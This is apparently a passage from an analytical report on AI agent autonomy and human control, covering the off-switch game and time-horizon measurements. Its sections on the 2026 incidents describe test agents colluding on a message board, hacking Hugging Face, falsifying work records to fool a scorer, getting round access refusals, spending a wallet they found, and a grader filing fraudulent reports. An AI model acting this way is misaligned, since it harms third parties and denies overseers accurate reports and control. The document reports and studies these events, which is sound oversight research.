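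He compares time horizons at 80% success. For real work, he uses internal data from OpenAI and Google. For benchmarks, he converts a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, into the time horizon METR would be expected to find. He also looks at the horizons in "AI 2027", a well-known scenario of very rapid progress.

| Source of the projected horizon | Multiple of OpenAI's real horizon | Multiple of Google's real horizon |
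|---|---|---|
| Index scores of the same models | 33 | 41 |
| "AI 2027" | 111 | 114 |
| Index score of the best model on 1 September | 133 | 177 |

The last row corresponds to a projected horizon of 26.7 hours. Dividing this by Naam's ratios gives real horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. He adds that OpenAI's horizon grew far more slowly than the projections did from June to October, so the gap is widening.

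Naam's explanation is that real work is messy, while a benchmark needs tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong. METR agrees with much of this. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's list of ways its original tasks differed from real ones. For example, they involved no other agents, and few required careful use of a limited resource. Naam credits METR with trying to close the gap, most recently in the November update by Kinniment and colleagues.

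In an addendum, Naam addresses three objections. The first is that the index may not be the ideal measure. This matters most for the last row, because METR did not measure the 26.7-hour horizon; Naam derived it from other benchmarks. On the illustrative curve in the previous section, a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours has an 80% horizon of only 8 hours, which is less than a third of Naam's figure but still 40 times as long as 12 minutes. A better index might therefore shrink the gap considerably without closing it.

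The second objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the companies whose data Naam uses. Outsiders can't easily settle this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep information from competitors. Naam calls this irresponsible. There is some reason to doubt that Anthropic's lead explains the gap, since none of the models Epoch AI tested on Epoch's own work met the standard it expects of employees. But without internal figures like OpenAI's, this remains a guess.

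The third objection, about impossible tasks, may be the most damaging to the exact ratios, because such tasks can greatly shorten an 80% horizon without any change in the model. METR removes faulty tasks from its suite, but researchers at work can ask for things that no one could do, such as finding a bug that isn't there. If 10% of tasks of every length were impossible, the 8-hour horizon in the earlier example would fall to about 3.6 hours. At 19% it would be about 15 minutes, and at 20% the model could never reach 80% success, however short the task. Nobody has shown that OpenAI's researchers ask for the impossible that often.

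The choice of 80% also affects Naam's claim about growth. METR's formula can turn OpenAI's four success rates into rough horizons, if each band of tasks counts as a single length in the middle of the band:

| Horizon implied by OpenAI's figures | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 50 minutes | 2 hours 15 minutes |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The October estimate at 80% is close to the 12 minutes implied by Naam's ratio, which suggests that his reading of OpenAI's data is about right. At 80%, the horizon hardly grew in seven months. At 50%, however, it grew by a factor of 2.6, doubling about every five months. That is somewhat slower than the 3.6-month doubling time in METR's latest update. These estimates are weak evidence, because each curve is drawn through only two points and the 80% figures lie well outside the range of the data. Still, the same data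 can look like stagnation or rapid growth, depending on the reliability required.

The two measurements also differ in what counts as failure. METR's agents receive complete instructions and work alone. A researcher at OpenAI may give a vague instruction and add the missing details later, and the task then counts as needing intervention even if it ends well. Some of the gap therefore comes from how people give instructions.

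Naam is right that a benchmark horizon of a working week doesn't mean a company can rely on an agent to finish a week's work. His evidence also weakens Anthropic's case for a deployment overhang. If agents need help with most half-day tasks, users who supervise them closely may have judged their ability correctly, and the overhang is smaller than METR's numbers suggest. But his ratios depend too much on his choices for us to estimate how much smaller.

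The low success rates offer only limited reassurance about human control. People have to step in often because agents fail often, which gives them regular chances to notice what an agent is doing. But an agent that fails at a four-hour task has still acted for some time with whatever permissions it had. OpenAI's data measure how often agents are useful when left alone, and a company may leave them alone much more often than that.

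### Agents that act through their users' accounts

Until recently, most agents with broad permissions worked for programmers. This autumn, technology companies began offering them to everyone. In September, OpenAI introduced personal agents called Dots as a rival to Meta's Muse. Each Dot has its own computer in the cloud and runs on GPT-6 Astra, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents*. OpenAI said Dots could schedule meetings, arrange travel and debug computer systems, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*.

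At first only subscribers to OpenAI's expensive Pro plan could use Dots. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, told Ortiz (*Dots opens up*, 2026) that Dots need a lot of computing power and that a limited launch would help OpenAI learn how people use them. About two months later, on 2 December, OpenAI extended Dots to the cheaper Plus plan worldwide, and it now switches them on by default for companies with ChatGPT Enterprise.

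Unlike a coding agent, a dot can start work without an instruction. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* says that dots "find ways to help before you ask". A dot might notice that an internet bill has gone up and look for a better deal, or spot a clash in a volunteer event's schedule and help rearrange the shifts. In another of OpenAI's examples, a dot sees that a television its user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves.

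In the television example, the human decides at the end, just before the dot contacts the shop. Dots can now sign in to websites with a password manager, but payments through OpenAI's Wallet feature also need the user's approval, Ortiz reported. This is close to L4 on Feng and colleagues' scale, where the agent returns to its user when it is stuck or about to do something consequential. The refund is the only one of OpenAI's five household examples that mentions approval, so it is unclear whether a dot would ask before, for example, messaging the volunteers about their shifts.

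These products also weaken the claim that today's AI acts only on instruction. A dot still pursues what it infers to be its user's interests, so it isn't choosing its own goals in the philosopher's sense. But the user no longer picks each task. She gives it access to her email and accounts, and it works out what needs doing. When it asks about the refund, she can refuse one she doesn't want, but being asked doesn't help her with a bill the dot misread or a better offer it never showed her.

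## Can people keep control of systems that work alone for long?

An agent that works alone all day but asks its user before spending her money is highly autonomous, yet she can still veto its actions when she is most likely to need to. If people could rely on agents to ask at such moments, control would not require low autonomy. There is a mathematical argument that a well-designed agent would have good reason to ask, but this year's incidents at OpenAI show that real agents can behave very differently.

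### The off-switch game

Almost any goal, even fetching coffee, gives a machine a reason to resist shutdown, whether or not it has a survival instinct, because it can't achieve the goal once it is switched off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this problem as a game between a robot and a human.

The robot is considering one action. It can take the action at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the human decides whether to allow it or press the off switch. The robot aims to do what is best for the human, but it isn't sure what that is. The human knows whether she wants the action, though she couldn't have written down all her wishes in advance.

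Suppose the programmer's overnight agent finds billing records that look like duplicates. It thinks there is an 80% chance that deleting them would help her, which is worth 10 points, and a 20% chance that they are real records, in which case deleting them would cost her 20. Doing nothing is worth 0. On average, the agent's options are worth:

- Deleting at once: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4
- Asking first: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

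Asking is worth twice as much because she vetoes the deletion only when it would hurt her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that this holds generally. If the human always chooses correctly, asking is never worse than the robot's best alternative, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. They write the robot's incentive to ask as

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

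where U is the value of the action to the human, E is the average over the robot's beliefs, and π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action of that value. In the example, Δ is 8 − 4 = 4.

This result doesn't limit how capable the robot is or how long it works. The original game has no penalty for interrupting people, but one is easy to add. If the penalty for waking the programmer is 1 point, the agent should still wake her about the billing records, because asking gains 4 points. If it were 99% sure that the records were duplicates, asking would gain only 0.2 points, so it should carry on without waking her. Such an agent could work all night and wake her only when asking would gain more than the 1-point penalty.

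### When the human errs or the machine is sure

The table shows what happens to the same decision if the human sometimes vetoes a good action or allows a bad one.

| Agent's confidence that the action is good | Acting at once | Asking, human never errs | Asking, human errs 10% of the time | Asking, human errs 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 6.8 | 3.2 |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 8.9 | 5.9 |
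| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9 | 6 |

An agent with 80% confidence should ask unless the person errs more than a third of the time. At 99% confidence, acting at once looks better if the person's error rate is above 2%. An agent that is certain gains nothing by asking even a perfect human, and it will ignore anyone who ever makes mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people mostly err when little is at stake, but their result follows the same pattern. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the right level of uncertainty as a fine balance, since a robot that is too unsure of what people want asks so often that it is useless.

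Sometimes an agent is right not to ask. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let its passenger switch it off. But an overconfident agent can make the same calculation and wrongly decide not to ask. Suppose there is an 80% chance that deleting the records is right, but the agent believes the chance is 99%, and the programmer errs 10% of the time. The agent will delete the records without asking because it expects this to be worth 9.7. The true expected value is 4, compared with 6.8 for asking.

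Automation bias undermines human control in a different way. The agent still asks and the programmer can still veto, but if she approves everything, her answer no longer depends on whether the action is good. Asking her then has the same value for both of them as acting at once.

The most important assumption is that the robot wants what is good for the human. Suppose instead that it wants a high score on a test, that cheating would raise the score by 10, and that the people running the test would certainly say no if asked. Asking is then worth 0 to the robot and cheating is worth 10, so it has no reason to consult people, even though it may be quite sure what they want.

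### Delegating to employees

Companies already rely on people who work alone for long periods. An accountant may go weeks without anyone checking her work, but her employer keeps control through spending limits, second signatures on large payments and a yearly audit. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their game to economists' models of this relationship, in which an employer must set wages so that an employee with her own interests will serve the company's. The robot in the game has no interests of its own, but problems arise because nobody can write a reward that gives it the right incentive in every situation, much as no employment contract can cover everything.

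Even so, employers have some safeguards that AI developers may lack. An accountant who steals risks losing her job, her licence and her freedom, which can deter her even when nobody is watching. It isn't clear what would deter an AI agent in the same way. A dishonest scheme that needs hundreds of employees will also probably meet someone who reports it, because people differ from one another. Hundreds of copies of one model may all make the same choice, as OpenAI found this summer.

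### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. It used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. In each task, an agent must attack a program through a specific flaw and retrieve a secret code as proof. OpenAI switched off the safeguards that normally block such work to measure the models' full ability. It ran the agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet.

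Some of the tasks were impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, the set includes 198 tasks that no model has ever solved. They make up 22% of the set but 93% of the tasks that the agents later discussed with each other.

Two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and wrote the best account of the agents' behaviour, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They found that about 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

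On 7 July, OpenAI started launching tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work in isolation. The next day, an agent stuck on an impossible task discovered that it could leave messages where the others would find them. About 1,200 agents used this message board, and by 13 July they had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. They quickly worked out how to produce the secret codes without solving the tasks. However, they believed an automated scorer would read the records of their work and fail them for cheating, so they looked for a way to fool it.

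Meanwhile, agents had found a way onto the internet, where they came across passwords left exposed by users of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets. From 11 July, about 700 agents took part in breaking into the company's systems. Wijk and colleagues think they were mainly looking for clues about how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer didn't read the records, so the agents could have got full marks by handing in the codes on the first evening.

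The agents' written reasoning shows that they knew the attack was out of bounds and unethical. Over 90% of those active on the board during the attack joined in anyway, partly because they expected the research to be useful and were generally inclined to help their peers. *The Hugging Face Incident*, a website that draws on METR's data, counts at least 20 agents that asked themselves whether to take part in the attack or in other cheating, and quotes three that considered warning a human. METR found no evidence that any of them did.

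At least 20% of the agents in the investigators' sample showed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their own work, and about 7% falsified some entries. All the falsified entries the investigators found were small tests, and the reasoning they saw was always about deceiving the scorer, not people. But the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read many millions of words of records, and they warn that it may have made the agents look better than they were.

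### Why the agents cheated

Part of the explanation is that OpenAI had unintentionally rewarded cheating. In one training task, an agent was supposed to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to access the original, copied it and was rewarded, which made similar behaviour more likely. When OpenAI reviewed the training of the models behind the attack, it found that cheating of this general kind had become more common as training went on.

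The agents made matters worse by rarely giving up on a task. The longer OpenAI let them work, the more likely they were to explore their surroundings and join the message board. In this respect, the incident supports the view that control requires low autonomy, since an agent that stopped after an hour would often have done no harm.

By working together, the agents also probably got further than any of them would have alone. One agent running short of budget passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget, and the newcomer became the main organiser of the cheating research. Other agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied a game with one robot and one switch, and left such complications for later work. Switching off a single agent in this group would have made little difference, because the others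 had its notes.

### When OpenAI noticed

OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. In May, agents in training began leaving each other messages on a board, and late that month an internal team saw one agent using the board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, which staff traced to agents in an ExploitGym test. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the staff on call decided they didn't need to stop the evaluation.

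On 5 July, after the agents' traffic had crashed a shared service, staff discovered that agents had taken control of it. They shut the service down, rebuilt it without the old messages, and let the tests resume on 7 July. OpenAI admits that the leaders responsible for handling incidents didn't yet understand what the message board meant. By 8 July, agents were back on the internet. They also set up a new board. Some of them ran on a model that had been in training while the earlier board existed, and erasing the messages didn't remove what that model had learned from using them.

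Hugging Face detected the break-in on its own and announced it on 16 July, without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, agents in further tests took over part of OpenAI's research infrastructure and set off another alarm. OpenAI's investigators then found stolen Hugging Face passwords and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Willison (2026) relates in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them, which is how the investigators learned that OpenAI was responsible, nine days after the break-in began.

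### The damage and the repairs

The agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took passwords and keys, and copied four private code repositories and some private data. Hugging Face found no evidence that the agents had altered the models it offers to the public. They also used a customer's account on another service and broke into a program run by a customer of the cloud computing company Modal. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had reached a dozen more websites.

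The damage was modest for an attack of this scale, partly because of luck. Most of the agents on the board stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, probably because some outside process ended their runs, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. The investigators don't know what the agents would have done with more time.

OpenAI stopped all work with the research model by 25 July. It has since put stronger barriers around its test environments and extended its automated monitoring of agents' written reasoning to training and testing. If the monitor flags something serious, staff now have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

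OpenAI also reran similar tests with the software and instructions from its coding product. In preliminary experiments, these reduced the models' tendency to attack systems outside the task to less than 1% of its previous level. If that result holds up, it is good evidence against the idea that control requires low autonomy, because the models behaved much better without being made less able. But OpenAI ran these experiments itself and designed them after it knew what had gone wrong.

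Monitoring may also become harder. Fortune (2026) reports that in OpenAI's evaluations of its next model, Astra, the model's written reasoning revealed substantially less about possible misbehaviour. Outsiders are less confident than OpenAI that the company can contain such systems. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) concludes that AI companies can no longer guarantee that their agents will stay inside test environments, and cites researchers who think better security alone won't be enough.

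### Did the agents go rogue?

Many headlines said that OpenAI's agents had gone rogue. Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, disagreed, telling Stokel-Walker (2026) in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* that the agent had done what OpenAI asked and had simply cheated. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thought "rogue" fitted if it meant behaviour far outside what OpenAI intended, but not if it meant that the model had developed malicious goals of its own. He said hacking another company was "definitely on the list of not okay" ways to do the task.

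Both men were speaking in July, when little was known, and the details that came out in August favour Hobbhahn. OpenAI had told the agents to use only the intended flaw and warned that they would fail if they used another approach, so they didn't do what they were asked. Woodward is still right that nobody has found evidence that the agents wanted to cause harm. One of the Hugging Face employees who studied the attack told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

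In a July statement quoted in *AI agent turns rogue in landmark cyber attack* (Moyo, 2026), OpenAI described the models as "hyper-focused" on solving the test. That description doesn't quite fit the agents that gave up their own chance of passing to help the others. One OpenAI researcher suggested that this behavior came from training them to cooperate. These agents were no longer pursuing only the goal that OpenAI had set them, though they may not have chosen a new one in the philosopher's sense.

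The dispute matters less for human control than it seems, because an agent that breaks into a company to pass a test does the same damage as one that does so out of malice. But the cause affects how the behaviour can be fixed. If bad rewards and impossible tasks caused it, developers can work on both.

### OpenAI's other cases

By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents, as Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, although it had called the Hugging Face incident an outlier that needed a rare combination of events. Most of these cases took place in May or June, and OpenAI generally discovered or disclosed them months later.

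In one case, an agent was denied access to data on hospital beds on a government website, but got round the restriction and downloaded 24 years of records. In another, on 26 June, an agent found the details of a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers hadn't given it and made a payment to complete its task. OpenAI discovered this in September.

Both agents had questioned in their written reasoning whether they were acting ethically, and the second had also wondered whether it had permission. In the off-switch game, that sort of doubt gives a robot a reason to ask the human. The agent with the wallet answered the question itself, reasoning that anybody could have stolen the money and that the owner had effectively abandoned it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had warned that their result might fail if the robot could settle its doubts without the human. They meant by getting real information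 about what the human wants, but a convenient argument can evidently settle an agent's doubts too.

In the most recent of the 19 cases, from 6 October, a model grading other models' work tried to submit fraudulent reports of its findings. This complicates OpenAI's plans to have AI oversee AI, as does the hospital case, in which an automated grader did not consistently object to the agent's behaviour.

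The case with the greatest political consequences involved Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. On 18 June an OpenAI agent entered a restricted part of Medicare's statistics portal, where it accessed public and non-public files (Coker, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, 2026). OpenAI told the government 12 weeks later, on 10 September. The company found no evidence that the agent had reached individual patients' records (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access*, 2026).

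OpenAI also did not publish everything it knew. Agents had been making changes to a German-language coding wiki since mid-May, more than 15,000 in all. After outside researchers documented this, OpenAI said it had not disclosed the case because it resembled others it had already shared, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune that the transparency laws passed so far in the United States wouldn't cover such events.

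OpenAI is unlikely to be the only company with this problem. Anthropic reported similar breaches in July, according to CTech's *OpenAI uncovers more rogue AI incidents as scrutiny of frontier models intensifies*. A company that publishes 19 cases may have looked harder than one that publishes none. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a database that relies mostly on public reports, warns that much more severe incidents may have gone unreported or undetected.

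### Does misconduct rise with ability?

A fair comparison would put models of different ability through the same situations. OpenAI's report on the July incident doesn't do that, but it contains some clues. In training runs that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly explored parts of their environment that were off limits. The overall rate of unauthorised messages between them hardly changed, but serious cases, such as sharing data they weren't meant to share, became much more common. Models normally become more able during training, so misconduct and ability may have risen together. But OpenAI had been rewarding some of this behaviour, which could explain the rise by itself.

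The research model was about the same size as GPT-5.6 Sol, yet nearly all of the agents in the attack ran on it. One possible reason is that OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. But nobody can compare the two models properly without knowing how many agents OpenAI launched on each.

In OpenAI's experiments, changes to its product's software and instructions made attacks on outside systems far rarer. This is the clearest sign that misconduct doesn't have to rise with ability, and it is encouraging for people who hope to combine control with high autonomy. But conditions can also make behaviour worse, so a developer could produce a well-behaved model and then lose some of the benefit by giving it harder tasks and more time.

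A low rate is also less reassuring when there are many agents. If OpenAI launched 20,000 in July, the low end of "tens of thousands", only 6% ever used the message board. Those few were enough, because each agent could use what the others had discovered. The average also doesn't show how much behaviour depended on circumstances. Nearly every agent that came across the board during the attack joined in. Testing one agent at a time would not reveal this group behaviour.

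An agent's ability also affects how much harm each lapse does. A weak agent that tries to leave its sandbox usually fails. Stokel-Walker quotes Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI cybersecurity at Meta, as saying that companies had run tests like OpenAI's for years, but that models had become capable enough for a failed test to do real damage. So expected harm can rise even if agents misbehave less often.

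### Models that suspect a test

A model that suspects it is being tested can look better behaved than it is. The *International AI Safety Report* had already noted in February that leading models were beginning to recognise tests. The same problem could affect OpenAI's experiments with its product's software and instructions.

Test results could be misleading if a model behaves better when it suspects a test. In a made-up example, a model suspects a test in 98% of test runs. It misbehaves in 1% of those runs and in 50% of the runs where it suspects nothing. Its measured rate of misbehavior is 0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 50%, or about 2%. If it rarely suspected a test in ordinary use, its real rate would be close to 50%.

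Real models may not be like this. A model can mention that it might be in a test and then do what it would have done anyway, just as an honest employee behaves the same whether or not the boss is watching. The agents in July knew they were in a test, but this didn't restrain them. They also believed that a scorer would check how they had got their answers, and most of those that thought about the check looked for ways to hide their cheating instead of stopping.

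A test can also exaggerate the problem. The July agents cheated to get a passing score, and in ordinary work there may be no scorer to fool. A model may therefore misbehave more or less often in use than it does in a test. To learn the real rate, companies would have to look for misconduct in ordinary work, where there are fewer signs of a test. They would then depend on noticing the misconduct, which OpenAI did badly.

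### Which parts of control held?

Directing failed first in all of these cases. The agents in July had clear instructions about which methods to use, and the agent that took the hospital data had run into an explicit refusal. Better instructions might have helped a little, but the agents hadn't misunderstood the ones they had.

The weakest part of human control was noticing what was going wrong. OpenAI's tools raised alarms before the break-in, and staff looked into them. They had time to react, since about two weeks passed between the alarm of 27 June and the attack, but they treated it as a security problem and fixed it without recognising that the agents were working together. In the Medicare and wallet cases, staff noticed nothing for months. Stephen Casper, who teaches public policy at Harvard, told Stokel-Walker that the July tests appeared to be neither well contained nor well monitored.

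People were able to stop the agents whenever they seriously tried. OpenAI ended the tests and shut down the research model, and the agents that Hugging Face locked out mostly waited or told the other agents that they had lost access. But the shutdown of 5 July lasted only three days because OpenAI restarted the same kind of test with the same models. Shutting agents down is of limited use if people restart them before understanding what went wrong.

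People could repair only some of the damage. Hugging Face replaced its stolen passwords and OpenAI rebuilt its systems, but neither could undo the copying of private data. In the cases of the hospital records and the Medicare files, the harm was already done by the time anyone found out.

The July incident therefore doesn't settle whether control requires low autonomy. The victim found the intruders before their owner did, which suggests that it does, but OpenAI had also removed safeguards, set impossible tasks and carried on after several warnings. Better evidence against the claim may be that OpenAI once paused internal use of a model until it had built new safeguards. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, praised the company for pausing and for describing the problem in detail, but objected that if a model will get round its restrictions whenever it can, safeguards don't fix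 the underlying fault.

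## What makes AI systems more autonomous, and how fast?

Safeguards built for today's agents will soon have to contain agents that can do more on their own. How soon depends on what enables agents to finish longer tasks, and small gains in reliability account for much of that.

### How small gains in reliability add up

Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of making a fatal mistake at each step of a task. Its chance of finishing n steps is 0.99ⁿ, which falls to one half at 69 steps. If its developers cut the chance of a fatal mistake to 0.1% per step, the agent has even odds of finishing 693 steps. It can now do tasks ten times as long, though someone who watched it take a single step would hardly notice the change.

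The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that METR's first results fit this pattern. In his model, an agent fails at a constant rate for each minute that a person would need for the task, so it has a half-life, like a radioactive atom. An agent with a half-life of one working day has a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work and a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. The chance of success at a task of length t, for an agent with half-life h, is

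S(t) = 0.5^(t/h)

The half-life is METR's 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is about a third as long, and the 99% horizon is 1/69 as long.

The model also predicts how long people who need more reliability must wait. When Ord was writing, time horizons doubled every seven months. At that rate, the 80% horizon reaches a given length about a year after the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon reaches it nearly four years after the 50% horizon. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, the waits shrink to about six months and just under two years.

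### Where the model goes wrong

Agents' measured success rates are lower than the half-life model predicts on short tasks and higher on long ones. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord dropped the model's assumption of a constant failure rate in February 2026, after Gus Hamilton fitted METR's data with a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution. The curve has an extra parameter, k, that determines how the failure rate changes during a task. The rate is constant if k is 1 and falls if k is less than 1. Hamilton's estimate of k was below 1 for every AI model and mostly about 0.6.

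The table applies three curves to an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours. The last column uses the curve used earlier to illustrate METR's method.

| Required chance of success | Constant failure rate | Weibull curve, k = 0.6 | METR's type of curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 35 minutes | 2 minutes | 12 minutes |
| 80% | 13 hours | 6 hours | 8 hours |
| 50% | 40 hours | 40 hours | 40 hours |
| 10% | 133 hours | 300 hours | 500 hours |

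The curves differ most at the extremes. In Hamilton's fits, the Weibull curve put the 99% horizon at a twentieth of what METR's type of curve gave, and the data didn't show which was right. An employer who needs an agent to succeed 99% of the time shouldn't trust any of these figures without testing the agent on the actual job.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that success rates on tasks of different lengths can't show that agents become more reliable as they get further into a task, because the long tasks and the short tasks are different tasks. Suppose that half of all tasks are easy, with a 1% chance of failure per step, and half are hard, with a 10% chance. An agent then succeeds at 63% of tasks with 10 steps, 47% of those with 20 and 34% of those with 40. If every task had the same failure rate per step, and the agent still succeeded at 63% of 10-step tasks, it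 would succeed at only 39% of 20-step tasks and 15% of 40-step tasks. Although the failure rate is constant within each task, it seems to fall as tasks get longer because nearly all the long tasks that the agent finishes are easy ones.

Running the same task several times can help separate the two explanations. Zhao cites anonymous work that used METR's repeated runs this way and found values of k above 1, which would mean agents become more likely to fail as a task goes on. But that conclusion holds only if the first steps of a long task are as hard as the same steps in a short one.

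Zhao tested that assumption in four experiments with two open models, using an artificial task in which a program could check each step. When the models had to do twice as many steps, they made more mistakes on the first steps, even though those steps hadn't changed. Multiplying the chances of success for each step therefore makes long tasks look easier than they are. The 69 and 693 steps are best read as showing how much reliability matters, not as predictions for a real agent.

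### Where the gains come from

Reinforcement learning, which produced much of the recent progress in coding and maths, makes each step more reliable. Suppose a developer gives a model a program with a bug and a set of tests. The model tries to fix the bug 100 times, and the tests pass five times. Training then makes the model more likely to do what it did in those five attempts, without anyone having to show it a solution. The developer repeats this with thousands of other bugs. The reward comes only at the end of each attempt, so training strengthens any habit that helps a long attempt succeed, such as rereading the instructions or testing one repair before starting the next.

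It also strengthens habits that merely satisfy the test. In March, METR reported on code changes that recent agents had written for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark made from real software problems. The software's maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the automatic tests. The cheating that OpenAI accidentally rewarded before the July attack is a more extreme case of the same problem.

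Tools let an agent check things that a model in a chat window would have to guess. For example, the agent can run its code, read the error message and try again. Memory helps an agent work around the limit on how much text a model can consider at once. The agent can write notes to a file for a later session, or another copy of itself, to read.

Zhao's experiments suggest that what an agent keeps in its prompt affects its accuracy. The longer version of the task gave the model longer lists to look things up in, and these lists seemed to cause the largest part of the drop in accuracy. For one of the models, they added only 144 tokens (words or parts of words) to the prompt. An agent that rereads only the notes it needs might therefore do better than one that keeps all of them in its prompt, though Zhao didn't test this.

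An agent can also become more reliable by recovering from its mistakes, even if it makes just as many. If it errs at 1% of steps but notices and repairs nine out of ten errors, its rate of fatal mistakes is 0.1%, and the length of task it can complete half the time rises from 69 steps to 693. In 2025, Ord thought that agents were not very good at this, because their results fit his model of a task as a chain of subtasks in which any failure ruins the whole. People seem to recover better. Hamilton's k for them was about 0.37, so their success rate falls more slowly on long tasks than an agent's does. Some of the difference may arise because METR's human results combine people of different skill, which flattens the curve just as combining easy and hard tasks does.

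Agents that recover better from setbacks can be harder for humans to control. They may treat a refusal as another obstacle to get past, as OpenAI's agent did when a government website denied it the hospital data.

A team of agents can divide a long task into shorter ones, and each agent starts its part with a fresh memory. But division alone doesn't make the result reliable. If a job has ten parts and each agent has a 95% chance of getting its part right, the chance that all ten are right is only 60%. That chance rises to 99.9% if three agents attempt each part, their failures are independent, and a test can pick out a correct answer. Copies of one model tend to fail at the same tasks, so the real gain is smaller.

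At OpenAI, a person often divides the work among agents. The company's September report says that its researchers use coding agents throughout the day, often in several sessions at once. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the bill for these agents can reach $23,000 a day for one researcher. The agents that attacked Hugging Face organised themselves, which shows that agents can also divide work without anyone planning it.

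### AI that speeds up AI research

All of these improvements take research, and AI now does some of it. Models write code and run experiments to help develop their successors, and each better model can do more of this work. If this feedback is strong enough, autonomy will grow faster and faster.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a small test of the first link. METR randomly assigned people to Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and gave them eight hours to speed up a script for training a model. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, so the newer model made them about 1.8 times as fast. This was a pilot with one task, and participants could measure their progress by timing the script, so the speed-up may be smaller in other research.

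The best evidence about a whole company is METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent 11 weeks, with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, examining Anthropic's data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and use of AI, and interviewing about 15 employees. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

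The main public measure behind this is AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable choices in METR's analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. This figure is lower either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or because its models are less specialised in benchmarks than other companies' are. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were close to 1.3 or 3.

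The estimate depends heavily on unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, METR could date each internal model from the day most of Anthropic's staff got access to it, but it didn't try out the unreleased models itself.

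METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, was not the cause. The 80% figure matters most for the feedback, but the public can't check it because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, including estimates of progress in algorithms and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR took no payment and controlled its own conclusions, so there is little reason to think it was hiding doubts. But readers have to trust its judgement much more on the cause of the acceleration than on the acceleration itself.

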